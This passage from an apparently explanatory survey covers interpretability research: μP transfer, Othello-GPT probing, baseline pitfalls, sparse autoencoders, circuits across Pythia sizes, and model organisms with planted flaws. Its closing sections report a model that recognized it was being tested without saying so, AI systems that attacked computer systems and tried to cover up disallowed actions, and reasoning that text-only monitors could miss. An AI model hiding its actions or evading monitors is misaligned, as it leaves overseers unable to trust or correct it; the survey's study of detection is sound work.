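
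### Reusing a learning rate on a wider network

The third theory concerns the learning rate, which takes a lot of compute to tune on a large model. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proposed μP (maximal update parametrization), a set of rules that should let developers find the best learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one.

The μP rules follow from how a neuron's summed input grows with width. A neuron in a network of width m adds up m inputs, each multiplied by a weight. At the start of training, the weights have random signs, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √m. Starting weights of size 1/√m keep the sum about the same size at any width. During training, the Adam optimizer changes each weight by about the learning rate η. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of canceling, and one step changes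 the sum by about η × m. Going from a width of 256 to 4,096 would make that change 16 times as large, so μP divides the learning rate for these weights by 16.

The size of the output weights determines whether the network learns new features. If they have size 1/√m, the m neurons can change the output by a fixed amount when each one changes by only 1/√m, because m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. Each neuron therefore changes less as the width grows, and in the limit the network stays in the lazy regime, where its features are fixed. With output weights of size 1/m, as in μP, each neuron has to change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so even an infinitely wide network learns features.

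The fixed-feature limit is easier to analyze, but Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems about it may not explain feature learning. Language models develop induction heads during training, which a network in that limit could not do.

μP has passed a test at scale. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion, which then outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning cost 7 percent as much as the full training run. Lingle (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploration of μ-Transfer*, found that the best learning rate usually carried over in transformers with 2 million to 10 billion parameters, with some exceptions.

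The reason for this success is less certain. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that μP's assumptions about how updates line up with inputs hold only briefly at the start of language-model training, and that weight decay then keeps the size of the changes similar across widths.

A simplified calculation shows how weight decay can do this. Each step adds about η² to the square of a weight, and decay with setting λ removes a fraction 2ηλ of it. The two balance when the update, relative to the size of the weight, is

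√(2ηλ)

If a developer divides the learning rate η by 16 for a wider network and leaves the weight decay λ unchanged, relative updates become four times smaller. Multiplying λ by 16 at the same time keeps them the same size. Kosson and colleagues found that good learning-rate transfer depends on this kind of adjustment, and that gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training can largely replace μP's scaling. A learning rate can therefore transfer even when the original explanation applies to only a short part of training.

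### Which predictions could have failed?

Of the three theories, μP faced the strictest test, because researchers chose the settings before they trained the large model. Its practical rule is confirmed for models of up to about 10 billion parameters, but its explanation is only partly confirmed. The superposition theory predicts an exponent of 1 from geometry, without fitting it to language models, and the measured exponents are close to 1. But the Chinchilla results were already public, and depth could also explain this exponent, so the claim that interference causes the scaling law is only partly confirmed.

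The quantization model can match almost any exponent for model size, because its skill frequencies are inferred from the scaling law it is meant to explain. Its prediction for data can be tested, and the reanalyzed Chinchilla results contradict it. This counts against the simplest version of the model, in which all skills are independent and need the same number of examples. Researchers have not tested whether language models learn in discrete units at all, because they have no way to identify the units before a model learns them.

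## When does the measuring method create the finding?

Two sets of measurements led to opposite conclusions about whether one published transformer used the Clock algorithm for modular addition. Researchers can also report a different mechanism for the same network by choosing different labels, baselines or test data.

### One square, two sets of labels

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. The network has eight layers and about 25 million weights. It learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares.

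Nobody gave the network the board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. The rate was 0.02 percent when the training data left out every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, so memorized games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. The best linear probe got 20.4 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. The best probe with a hidden layer got 1.7 percent wrong, compared with 25.4 percent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

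In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the color of the player about to move. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 percent.

A single square shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the network stores a number m for the square F5, where m is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

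| Disc on F5 | Player about to move | m | s | \|m + s\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A linear probe for "mine" only has to read m. But m is +1 for half of the black cases and half of the white ones, so m alone doesn't reveal the color. A linear probe can't read the color from m and s together either, because if we plot m against s, the two black cases are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the two white cases. A nonlinear probe can compute |m + s| with two ReLU neurons and read the color from that. The nonlinear probes had therefore probably done part of the computation themselves.

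"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better. Both players follow the same rules, so the network can use the same neurons to find legal moves for either color.

### Edits that worked for both descriptions

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. They changed the activations until their nonlinear probe classified one square as a different color, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. The edit worked even for boards that legal play can't produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

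Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors. Interventions supported both descriptions of the representation, although only one explains why a linear probe works. The player about to move is fixed at any point in a game, so changing a black disc to white is the same edit as changing "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. An intervention can show that a network uses some information without showing that the researcher has correctly described how the network represents it.

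Both groups also edited several layers in the same run. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that a stricter test would edit the representation at one layer and let the rest of the network compute from the edited version. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers, perhaps because later layers still use information from earlier ones.

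Comparing probe directions can mislead too. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on more than one version of the rules. For one pair of versions, the probe directions were only moderately similar, but the first version's probe could edit boards in the second about as accurately as the second version's own probe. Judging by similarity alone would have underestimated how much the two representations share.

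But the board representation doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. Editing the board representation still changed its late-game predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding moves, some of which don't need the whole board.

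The training data also matter. When Li and colleagues trained the same design on about 110,000 championship games, its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, and nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4 percent of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study in which such a network predicted different moves for the same board depending on how the game had reached it.

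Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, learned the Othello board when trained on the game. This extends earlier Othello results to other architectures, but it does not show what a model learns about the world from ordinary text.

### Rules for small parts of the board

Even an accurate probe doesn't show how Othello-GPT works out the board. The network has only eight layers, so it can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time, as a simple program would. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that the network combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the errors.

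The researchers also found 610 neurons that each almost perfectly detect patterns that make one particular move legal. Switching off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percent and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 percent, so those neurons normally lower that probability.

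Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. That count depends on the method. Each tree was limited to four questions in a row, so it might miss a neuron that follows a rule with five conditions. The researchers also chose which concepts the questions could use, including "mine" and "yours".

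To test the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions with that pattern. This happened in only 8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons clearly contribute to the moves their rules describe, but in most positions the network must have other ways to predict those moves.

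Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm. A reader of their report objected that even a short program would look like many unrelated local checks if a computer ran all its steps in parallel. Finding many rules in the neurons therefore doesn't prove that the whole computation has no simple description. This also applies to the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models doing arithmetic.

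### What an untrained network already contains

A probe can succeed because the answer was already in the input. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) demonstrates this with transformers trained on one step of the Collatz sequence. Given the digits of a number n, the network outputs the digits of T(n), which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd.

In base 8, the number 173 is written 255. Its remainder on division by 8 is the last digit, 5. Its remainder on division by 16 is 13, which depends only on the last digit and on whether the second-to-last digit is odd or even. A probe can recover both remainders from the raw digits. T(173) is 520, or 1010 in base 8, and its leading digit is much harder to find because it can depend on carries from every position.

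Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained the same linear probes on the raw digits, an untrained encoder (the half of the network that reads the input), and a trained encoder at two stages. The network began to solve new problems reliably around step 44,000.

| What the probe reads | n mod 16 | Leading digit of T(n) | Total carry depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input digits | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.904 |
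| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.992 |

A perfect score for n mod 16 is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything. The trained encoder beat both baselines only on the leading digit and the carry depth, which combine several digit positions. The untrained encoder also beat the raw digits on these two targets, probably because its random weights mix the digits in ways a linear probe can use, so a comparison with the raw digits alone would have overstated the effect of training.

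A different experiment showed that the trained encoder's extra features are useful. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze an encoder and trained a new decoder, the half that writes the answer, on 1,000 numbers. The decoder reached 96 percent accuracy with a trained encoder and 27 percent with a random one. When trained on 50,000 numbers, the decoder was almost perfectly accurate even with the random encoder. So this test can also fail to show what the encoder learned if the new decoder has enough training data to succeed without it.

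The same problem appears in a standard language model architecture. Probes on an untrained Pythia-160M perfectly recovered the remainder when a number n is divided by 2, 4 or 8. For n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8, their accuracy was between 73 and 94 percent, and pretraining raised both to 100 percent within 1,000 steps. Before fine-tuning on the task, a pretrained Pythia-1.4B got none of the answers right, but a probe on the model recovered T(n) mod 8 perfectly.

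This is less of a problem when 347 is a single token, since the final 7 isn't a separate part of the input. Findings from models with such tokens can still mislead in other ways. For example, Fourier spikes can appear even when no linear probe can read the corresponding remainders.

A baseline can also be too weak. Linear probes on an untrained Othello-GPT got at least 71 percent of squares right in the study by Li and colleagues, but at most 37 percent in the one by Nanda and colleagues. Always answering "empty" would get about 53 percent right, so the lower figure makes the trained network look more impressive than it should. The main result is still valid, because the 99.6 percent accuracy on the trained network is far above either baseline.

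### Simplified copies that fail on new data

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the directions along which the activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified copy of a network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar data.

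In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. After "([{}", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". The trained networks seemed to find the nesting depth in the first layer, then attend to the most recent unmatched bracket in the second.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries of the second layer, which determine where it attends. When they kept only four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The same happened when they clustered the keys and queries and replaced each one with the center of its cluster.

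The original got about 75 percent of brackets right in tests with deeper nesting than in training. A copy with eight directions failed on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The simplified activations seemed to keep broad features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lose finer ones that the network needed for new data. A feature that accounts for little of the variation in the training data can still be essential on other data.

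Another simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, the copy matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A researcher who relied on this copy would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

They found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Copies with simplified attention heads matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head, which seemed to be an induction head, reduced agreement on these names to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the other languages.

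Modular addition largely avoids this problem because researchers can test every possible pair of numbers, which they can't do with a language model's inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, tested the causal effect of their helix on sums of numbers below 100, which doesn't show how well it describes larger numbers. Friedman and colleagues did not test large language models, so the size of these gaps in such models remains an open question.

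### A dictionary that is too sparse

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders must also choose how many dictionary entries should be active at once, on average. They call this number L0 and often treat it as a matter of preference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial activations made from known features and found that setting L0 incorrectly caused the autoencoders to learn incorrect features.

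The first example has five features at right angles to one another, each active 40 percent of the time, so two are active on average. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. With L0 = 2, the autoencoder recovered all five features. With L0 = 1.8, it mixed some of the co-occurring feature into the entries for the other four, even though training started from the correct solution. If that feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the four entries contained a negative amount of it.

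A simplified case shows why training favors this mixing. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and B is present in half the inputs that contain A. If the autoencoder can use only one entry for these inputs, an entry that points exactly at A misses B half the time, for an average squared reconstruction error of 0.5. Tilting the entry 30 degrees toward B reduces the error to about 0.19, but the entry no longer represents a single feature.

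The same thing happened with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 = 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild activations at a given sparsity, and by that measure they would reject the correct dictionary here. Setting L0 too low affected every entry, while setting it too high still left many entries correct.

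This failure doesn't require superposition, since the features in these experiments don't overlap. A related failure called feature absorption, in which an autoencoder merges a general feature into a more specific one, doesn't require it either. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and every dog is also an animal. An accurate dictionary represents a dog with two entries, whose activities total 2. A dictionary with an entry halfway between the two directions uses only that entry, with an activity of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second is sparser.

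In the second dictionary, the "animal" entry is active for cats and horses but not for dogs. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals.

### Checks in language models

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of mixing. They measured the average overlap between dictionary directions, ignoring its sign. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0.

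In autoencoders with 32,768 entries trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of entries were also most useful across a set of more than 100 classification tasks when L0 was near 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which suggests that they mix features.

The exact best L0 is less clear. In one layer of Gemma, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of settings. At L0 = 750 in another layer, some entries seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, so a single value may not suit them all. A type of autoencoder that learns a separate threshold for each entry did better when L0 was high. Low L0 does harm in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, but the mixing is inferred, so these results partly confirm the toy finding.

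Mixing could also make related features look more alike than they are, which may explain some of the clustering that Anthropic researchers saw in autoencoder features. It can't explain the clusters that Prieto and colleagues found, because those were in a network's own feature directions.

Othello-GPT's board-state features are known, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 such features, although linear probes can read the board almost perfectly. Their own results depended on the type of autoencoder. They tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activations shift between moves, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original activations scored about 0.68. Several of the eight types of autoencoder scored higher, with the best at about 0.75, but others did not.

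Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score on those evaluations doesn't show that an autoencoder has discovered the model's own features.

Sparse autoencoders can still be useful for detecting a concept or steering a model, because those uses only require a direction that works. A claim about the model's mechanism requires more evidence, and the relevant measure is how much a trained dictionary improves on one with random directions.

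## Do mechanisms carry over from small language models to frontier ones?

Researchers have tested most toy results on open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 200 times as many, and outsiders can't examine the weights of closed models such as Claude. One way to judge whether a mechanism is likely to carry over to frontier models is to track how it changes across smaller models of different sizes.

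### The heads change but the steps remain

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained each model on 300 billion tokens and saved 154 checkpoints. The four tasks were easy enough for small models to do.

| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation |
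|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" |
| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" |
| Greater than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" |

For the saved versions, Tigges and colleagues estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance when all the other connections carried activations from a different prompt. In the indirect-object task, Mary gives the drink in that prompt, so the right answer is "John".

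One study compared circuits from different points in training using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of four heads each that share three heads have a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. By this measure, circuits tended to be more stable in larger models, but the pronoun circuit could change considerably even late in training.

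Individual heads also changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which raised the logit of the next item in a sequence, stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a head six layers later started. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how Pythia-160M solves the indirect-object task at the end of training:

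1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct later heads away from John, the subject of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

They then disabled the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect on the answer by the effect of disabling every component that could feed into the same step. This ratio was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads in the last step. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed, and it was also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

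This is good evidence that models of different sizes can share an algorithm without using corresponding heads. However, Tigges and colleagues traced the algorithm for only one of the four tasks, and a score of 50 percent means that components outside the known groups account for half of the effect. The models also differed in some details. The larger models used heads that detect duplicate tokens, while Pythia-160M did not. In Pythia, copy-suppression heads help by making the wrong name less likely, but in the model where researchers first described this circuit, they made the right name less likely.

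Larger models also had circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the tasks. Finding all the heads involved could therefore take more work in a frontier model, even if it follows the same three steps.

The Pythia models learned each task after a similar number of training tokens, and beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On the indirect-object task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Tigges and colleagues see the similar timing as support for the quantization model of scaling, in which models learn the most frequently needed skills first. But all Pythia models train on the same data, so the timing would also fit any other theory in which the data determine when a model learns a skill.

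Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. This matters for frontier models because small models lack their most distinctive abilities, so there is no small-model circuit for comparison.

### What two models can have in common

Trott proposes five kinds of match between mechanisms, and each leads to a different prediction about a model that nobody has examined yet. The table applies all five to previous-token heads.

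| Correspondence | What it would predict |
|---|---|
| Functional | Other models also have heads that do this |
| Positional | The heads are in similar layers, for example near the middle |
| Developmental | They appear after about 2 billion training tokens |
| Relational | They supply information to induction heads in later layers |
| Configurational | Their weights lie in the same region of weight space |

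Trott considers a functional match the minimum for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Other kinds of match can strengthen the case, or show how the circuits differ. The circuits in Pythia match in function and development across model sizes, but the swaps within Pythia-160M show that a function can change position even within a single training run.

Trott tested Pythia models of four sizes on ten English stories and found that the strongest previous-token head in each run developed in much the same way during training. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95 percent of the variance. In larger models, these heads developed slightly earlier, and their attention to the preceding token rose more steeply and peaked higher.

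In the smallest model, however, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, although only the random seed differed. If one run had such a head, another run would probably have one too, but not necessarily in the same layer.

The study could not detect the kind of swap that Tigges and colleagues found, because the highest score stays the same when one head replaces another. Trott also deliberately chose an easy case, a simple behavior in closely related models, reasoning that generalization should work there if it works anywhere.

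Repeating the study on a frontier model would require saved versions from several training runs, which Trott notes most developers don't release. With only one finished model, researchers can't tell whether a feature of its circuits comes from its design and data or from its random seed.

### Reading neurons in very large models

Circuit studies of production models cannot use some of these checks. For example, Anthropic's account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a replacement model, so the original MLPs might work differently.

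Other researchers are studying individual neurons again. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, such as a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

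If this result holds up, the unreadable neurons in that layer were an artifact of the setup, and it would remove one of the best-known reasons for thinking that neurons mix unrelated features at random. Language models could still have superposition, since their tokens alone can outnumber their dimensions.

Cammarata also writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes another Goodfire post, in which removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a model with expert blocks raised its loss by 2.9 percent. That increase is small for so large a cut, but not negligible. If doubling a model's size lowers its loss by about 6 percent, as in the Pythia models, we would expect roughly the same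 increase from making the model 30 percent smaller.

Knowing when a neuron is active is only part of understanding a mechanism. Researchers have described the neurons involved in addition in Llama models both as waves and as collections of rules, and they still disagree about the algorithm. testingthewaters also points out that nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models whose architectures the leading laboratories keep secret.

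### Small models with a planted flaw

Nobody knows the mechanisms of a frontier model, so researchers can't check an interpretability tool's results against them. Instead, they often test tools on model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to show a known behavior. A good tool should let researchers find that behavior without knowing it in advance. Model organisms are closer to real models than toy models are, because they start from an ordinary language model, but the trained behavior is still artificial.

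Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that many planted flaws are unusually easy to detect. They examined 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, and some kept a word secret. One developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

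Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations h:

d = average(h_tuned − h_original)

The texts were unrelated to the flaw, but d still revealed it. When the researchers converted d into tokens, the tokens for the model trained on number sequences included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Those for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks" and other investment-related words such as "options". When the researchers added a multiple of d to the first model's activations as it answered a request for a joke about a barista, it wrote about cats.

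An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the model organisms. An agent without the results did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every fine-tuning example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along d with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models and lowered it on ordinary text in two. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning seems to have changed the representations so much that almost any such replacement did harm.

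Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that finds planted flaws by reading these traces could therefore miss a flaw that developed during broad training.

To weaken the traces, Minder and colleagues mainly tested mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. One unrelated text for every ten examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade was no better than the grade for naming the general subject. But mixing could also weaken the planted behavior. In Llama 3.2 1B, one unrelated text per ten examples reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model learned the false facts less well. Using fewer fine-tuning examples had a similar drawback. They recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behavior.

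### The same flaw can be easy or hard to find

Detection could drop after mixing partly because the flaw itself is weaker. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by adjusting the training so that models with the same flaw showed it about equally often. They worked with OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b-it and gave each model one of three harmless flaws: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

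They planted the quirks with chat transcripts, with documents that contained the quirk, or with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns to prefer one of two answers. They used each of these with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which made six methods. A seventh, "integrated" method repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk included in its data. The seven methods produced 61 models.

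They also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher.

One of the tools they tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often it led to the right quirk when the prompts were unrelated to that quirk.

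| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model given DPO after its normal training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from an integrated DPO model | 4.8% |

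The quirks were much harder to find in distilled models, even though these models showed them about as often as their teachers did. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual fine-tuning data leaves traces in the model. A distilled model learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't acquire those traces.

The integrated models were also among the hardest to read with activation oracles and with steering, which adds activation differences to a model as it generates text. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods often changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Submarine models trained on newly generated synthetic examples were harder to read than those trained on existing data. Shuffling the training examples made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only for the cake quirk.

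Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than the earlier study by Minder and colleagues suggested. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it made the activation oracle clearly less accurate in two, made it clearly more accurate in two, and left its accuracy about the same in four. Minder and colleagues had tested mixing only on models trained on documents containing false facts, had used different tools, and had kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed rather than the strength of the behavior. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

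The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with its original, an otherwise identical version without the flaw. Auditors of a frontier model often have no such version. Good results from these comparisons are therefore weaker evidence of how well a tool would work on a finished production model.

Matching two model organisms on behavior may also not make them comparable. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model organism should show the intended behavior reliably, keep its general abilities, and have text and activations that look natural on unrelated prompts. It lists Szablewski and colleagues' study as measuring only the rate of the target behavior, so differences in the models' other abilities or in how natural their activations are could have contributed to the study's results.

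Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several quirks and many training methods, with distilled models as difficult cases. They added all their own quirks after pretraining, to models with only about a billion parameters, and they expect flaws that arise earlier to be harder to find. In a summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, they add that even integrated training probably gives different results from fully realistic training. The evidence so far shows that a detection rate from one kind of model organism doesn't carry over to another, and there is even less reason to expect it to hold for a frontier model.

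### From mechanisms to monitoring

Some newer tools describe in words what a model's activations contain, without identifying a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. More accurate reconstructions earn a higher reward.

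Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to three production models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In an audit before the release of Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so in its answers. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was important because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthfulness, so a description could contain a false statement and still allow a good reconstruction.

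Agents that used the method also did better than baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Unlike the audit of Opus 4.6, this test has a known right answer, but its result may depend on how they trained the flaw into the model.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. People investigating such incidents often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

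The change also reflects what newer models can do. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's text could therefore miss more of what leads to its answers, which makes developing monitors that read activations more urgent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems on which researchers can measure their progress. Nanda had led the work that reverse-engineered the modular addition transformer.

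These priorities make it less likely that the two teams will soon test whether frontier models use the mechanisms found in toy networks. A monitor can be useful if it accurately detects what a model represents, even when nobody knows the algorithm that produced the representation, so a successful monitor would not confirm that the model adds numbers with a Clock or copies text with a two-head circuit.
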